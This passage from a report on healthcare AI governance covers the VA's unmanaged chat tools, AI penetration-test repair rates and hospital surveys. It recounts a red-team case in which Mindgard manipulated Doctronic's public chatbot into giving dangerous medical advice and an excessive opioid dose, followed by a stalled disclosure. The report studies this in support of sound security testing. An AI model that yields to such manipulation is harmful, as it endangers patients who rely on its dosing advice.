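One of the guide's lead authors, Ed Gaudet, has a commercial interest in this advice because his company, Censinet, sells risk management software. Censinet (2026) announced new AI products alongside a benchmarking study of 54 healthcare organisations, which it delivered with the council, the American Hospital Association and others. According to Censinet's *2026 Healthcare Cybersecurity & AI Benchmarking Study Executive Summary* (2026), many of these organisations have governance structures but lack the means to manage AI risk at scale. Hospitals that accept this finding may well buy software to fill the gap. The claim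 may still be true, but Censinet's commercial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from people who do not sell governance tools.

### A government health system without a clear owner

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that could involve patient information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another and classed 79 as clinical, most of them for writing notes. VA had classed its AI scribe as high-impact, which triggered testing before launch and continued monitoring. It had not classed the chat tools as high-impact, although many of the shared prompts were for similar work.

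One VA leader told the inspectors that the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This is defensible, because the clinician using a tool is often the first to see its mistakes. But one clinician can't see a pattern across many hospitals, and nobody else had a clear duty to look for one. Two teams coordinated VA's healthcare AI without a formal governance relationship, and neither coordinated with VA's patient safety centre when introducing the chat tools.

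In 2025 the centre had asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system that staff use to report errors and near misses, to add AI to the system's listed causes. The request produced no formal decision. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and when the inspectors searched it they found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the tools were safe, because staff had no category for AI errors and VA had no way to identify notes that AI had written. In a January memo, the VA Office of Inspector General (2026) warned that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

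The inspectors were reviewing patient safety and did not try to break into any systems. They found the problem while the governance was missing, and their memo led VA to add a patient safety representative to an AI subcommittee. A finding can therefore prompt an organisation to create some governance, but these inspectors had legal authority, which a hospital engineer lacks, to examine VA and publish the results.

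The repair is also taking much longer than the review. The inspectors finished their analysis in under four months, including a pause for a government shutdown. VA's action plan aims to complete all three of their recommendations by April 2027, 15 months after the memo. Much of that work is deciding which clinical uses to allow and who is responsible for them, which VA could have done before it introduced the tools.

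### An outside test that reached the wrong system

Doctronic is a start-up whose AI renews prescriptions in a pilot programme in Utah. In January 2026, Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into giving dangerous medical advice. It also got the chatbot to recommend an excessive opioid dose in a summary for a doctor. Mindgard used accounts it had created for the research, and did not request any prescriptions or access real patients' records.

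Mindgard had more trouble reporting the problem than finding it. According to the timeline in its *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, Mindgard discovered the weaknesses on 9 January and asked Doctronic on 23 January how to report them. A support employee replied, received the details and passed them to an internal team that day. Two days later, an automated message closed the request. Mindgard replied on 27 January that the problem remained and that it intended to publish, but another automated message closed the request on 29 January. Mindgard published on 3 March.

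Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, said the company welcomes responsible disclosure and does its own adversarial testing, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), he said the Utah system can only renew existing prescriptions from a list of 190 medicines, checks doses against outside databases, and refers unusual cases to a doctor. Utah's Office of AI Policy said it had known about this type of risk before the pilot and had required several layers of protection.

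Controls of this kind work even if a model writes something dangerous, so Doctronic may have had good reasons to tolerate the weakness in its chatbot. But the automated messages gave Mindgard no reasons, no repair date and no name of anyone who had accepted the risk. Mindgard therefore couldn't tell whether Doctronic had repaired the fault, accepted it or lost track of it, though the finding may still have had an owner inside the company.

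The case also shows the limits of testing without permission. Mindgard tested the public chatbot, while the pilot ran separately under state supervision. When Pavelle said the Utah system would have rejected the same attacks, Mindgard's founder replied that his company could not prove or disprove that another version existed. An agreement with Doctronic and Utah could have given the testers a copy of the system that renews prescriptions.

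### What repair rates and surveys add

Organisations generally seem to repair AI faults less often than other faults. The Cyentia Institute analysed more than 16,500 penetration tests that the testing company Cobalt carried out at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Customers fixed 38% of the high-risk findings from tests of AI and language model applications, the lowest rate for any type of test. The typical organisation fixed 86% of its high-risk findings of all kinds. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because one describes a type of test and the other a typical organisation, but the gap is probably too large for this difference to explain fully.

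Findings from AI tests were also more serious, with 32% rated high risk compared with 12% across all tests. A team that starts testing its AI should therefore plan for more repairs than usual.

The low repair rate doesn't prove that governance is missing, because some AI faults have no complete repair and others depend on a vendor for repair. But the rate was only 21% a year earlier, which suggests that organisations can fix many of the faults they have been leaving open.

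Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) attributes faster repairs to better structure rather than bigger budgets. Teams that tested as part of a continuous programme were 4.5 times as likely to fix critical findings within three days as teams that tested occasionally or only for compliance. This supports the view that organisation matters after a test, but well-run companies may simply be better at both testing and repairs, and Cobalt sells testing programmes. The report also exaggerates slightly when it states that two serious AI faults stay open for each one fixed, since a repair rate of 38% leaves about 1.6 open.

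About three-quarters of hospitals told ASTP that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four or more, according to Healthcare Dive. This suggests that a lack of somebody in charge is not the main difficulty. Several groups can share the work well if each has a distinct task. But if the fax finding went to four groups, each might expect another to pay for the pharmacist's time.

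In a 2025 survey by the Healthcare Financial Management Association, 70% of health system finance chiefs reported some kind of AI governance process. Only 18% of health systems reported a mature AI programme, and these tended to be large, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems*. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) describes a smaller survey of just over two dozen health system leaders, which found significant gaps in validation and testing environments. A hospital could therefore have a governance committee but no safe environment for testing how its AI system handles a forged fax.

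None of this evidence compares hospitals that set up governance first with hospitals that tested first, so it can't show which should come first. It fits better with a small amount of governance at the start than with a full programme. For the discharge assistant, one page would be enough to name the system owner, who can authorise or stop a test, who can switch the assistant off, the budget for repairs, and who may accept a risk and for how long. The chief executive of a small hospital could agree it with the heads of medicine, nursing, privacy and IT in an afternoon, and threat modelling could begin the same week. If a finding later called for a repair that nobody named on the page could afford, the hospital would have a specific reason to involve its board.
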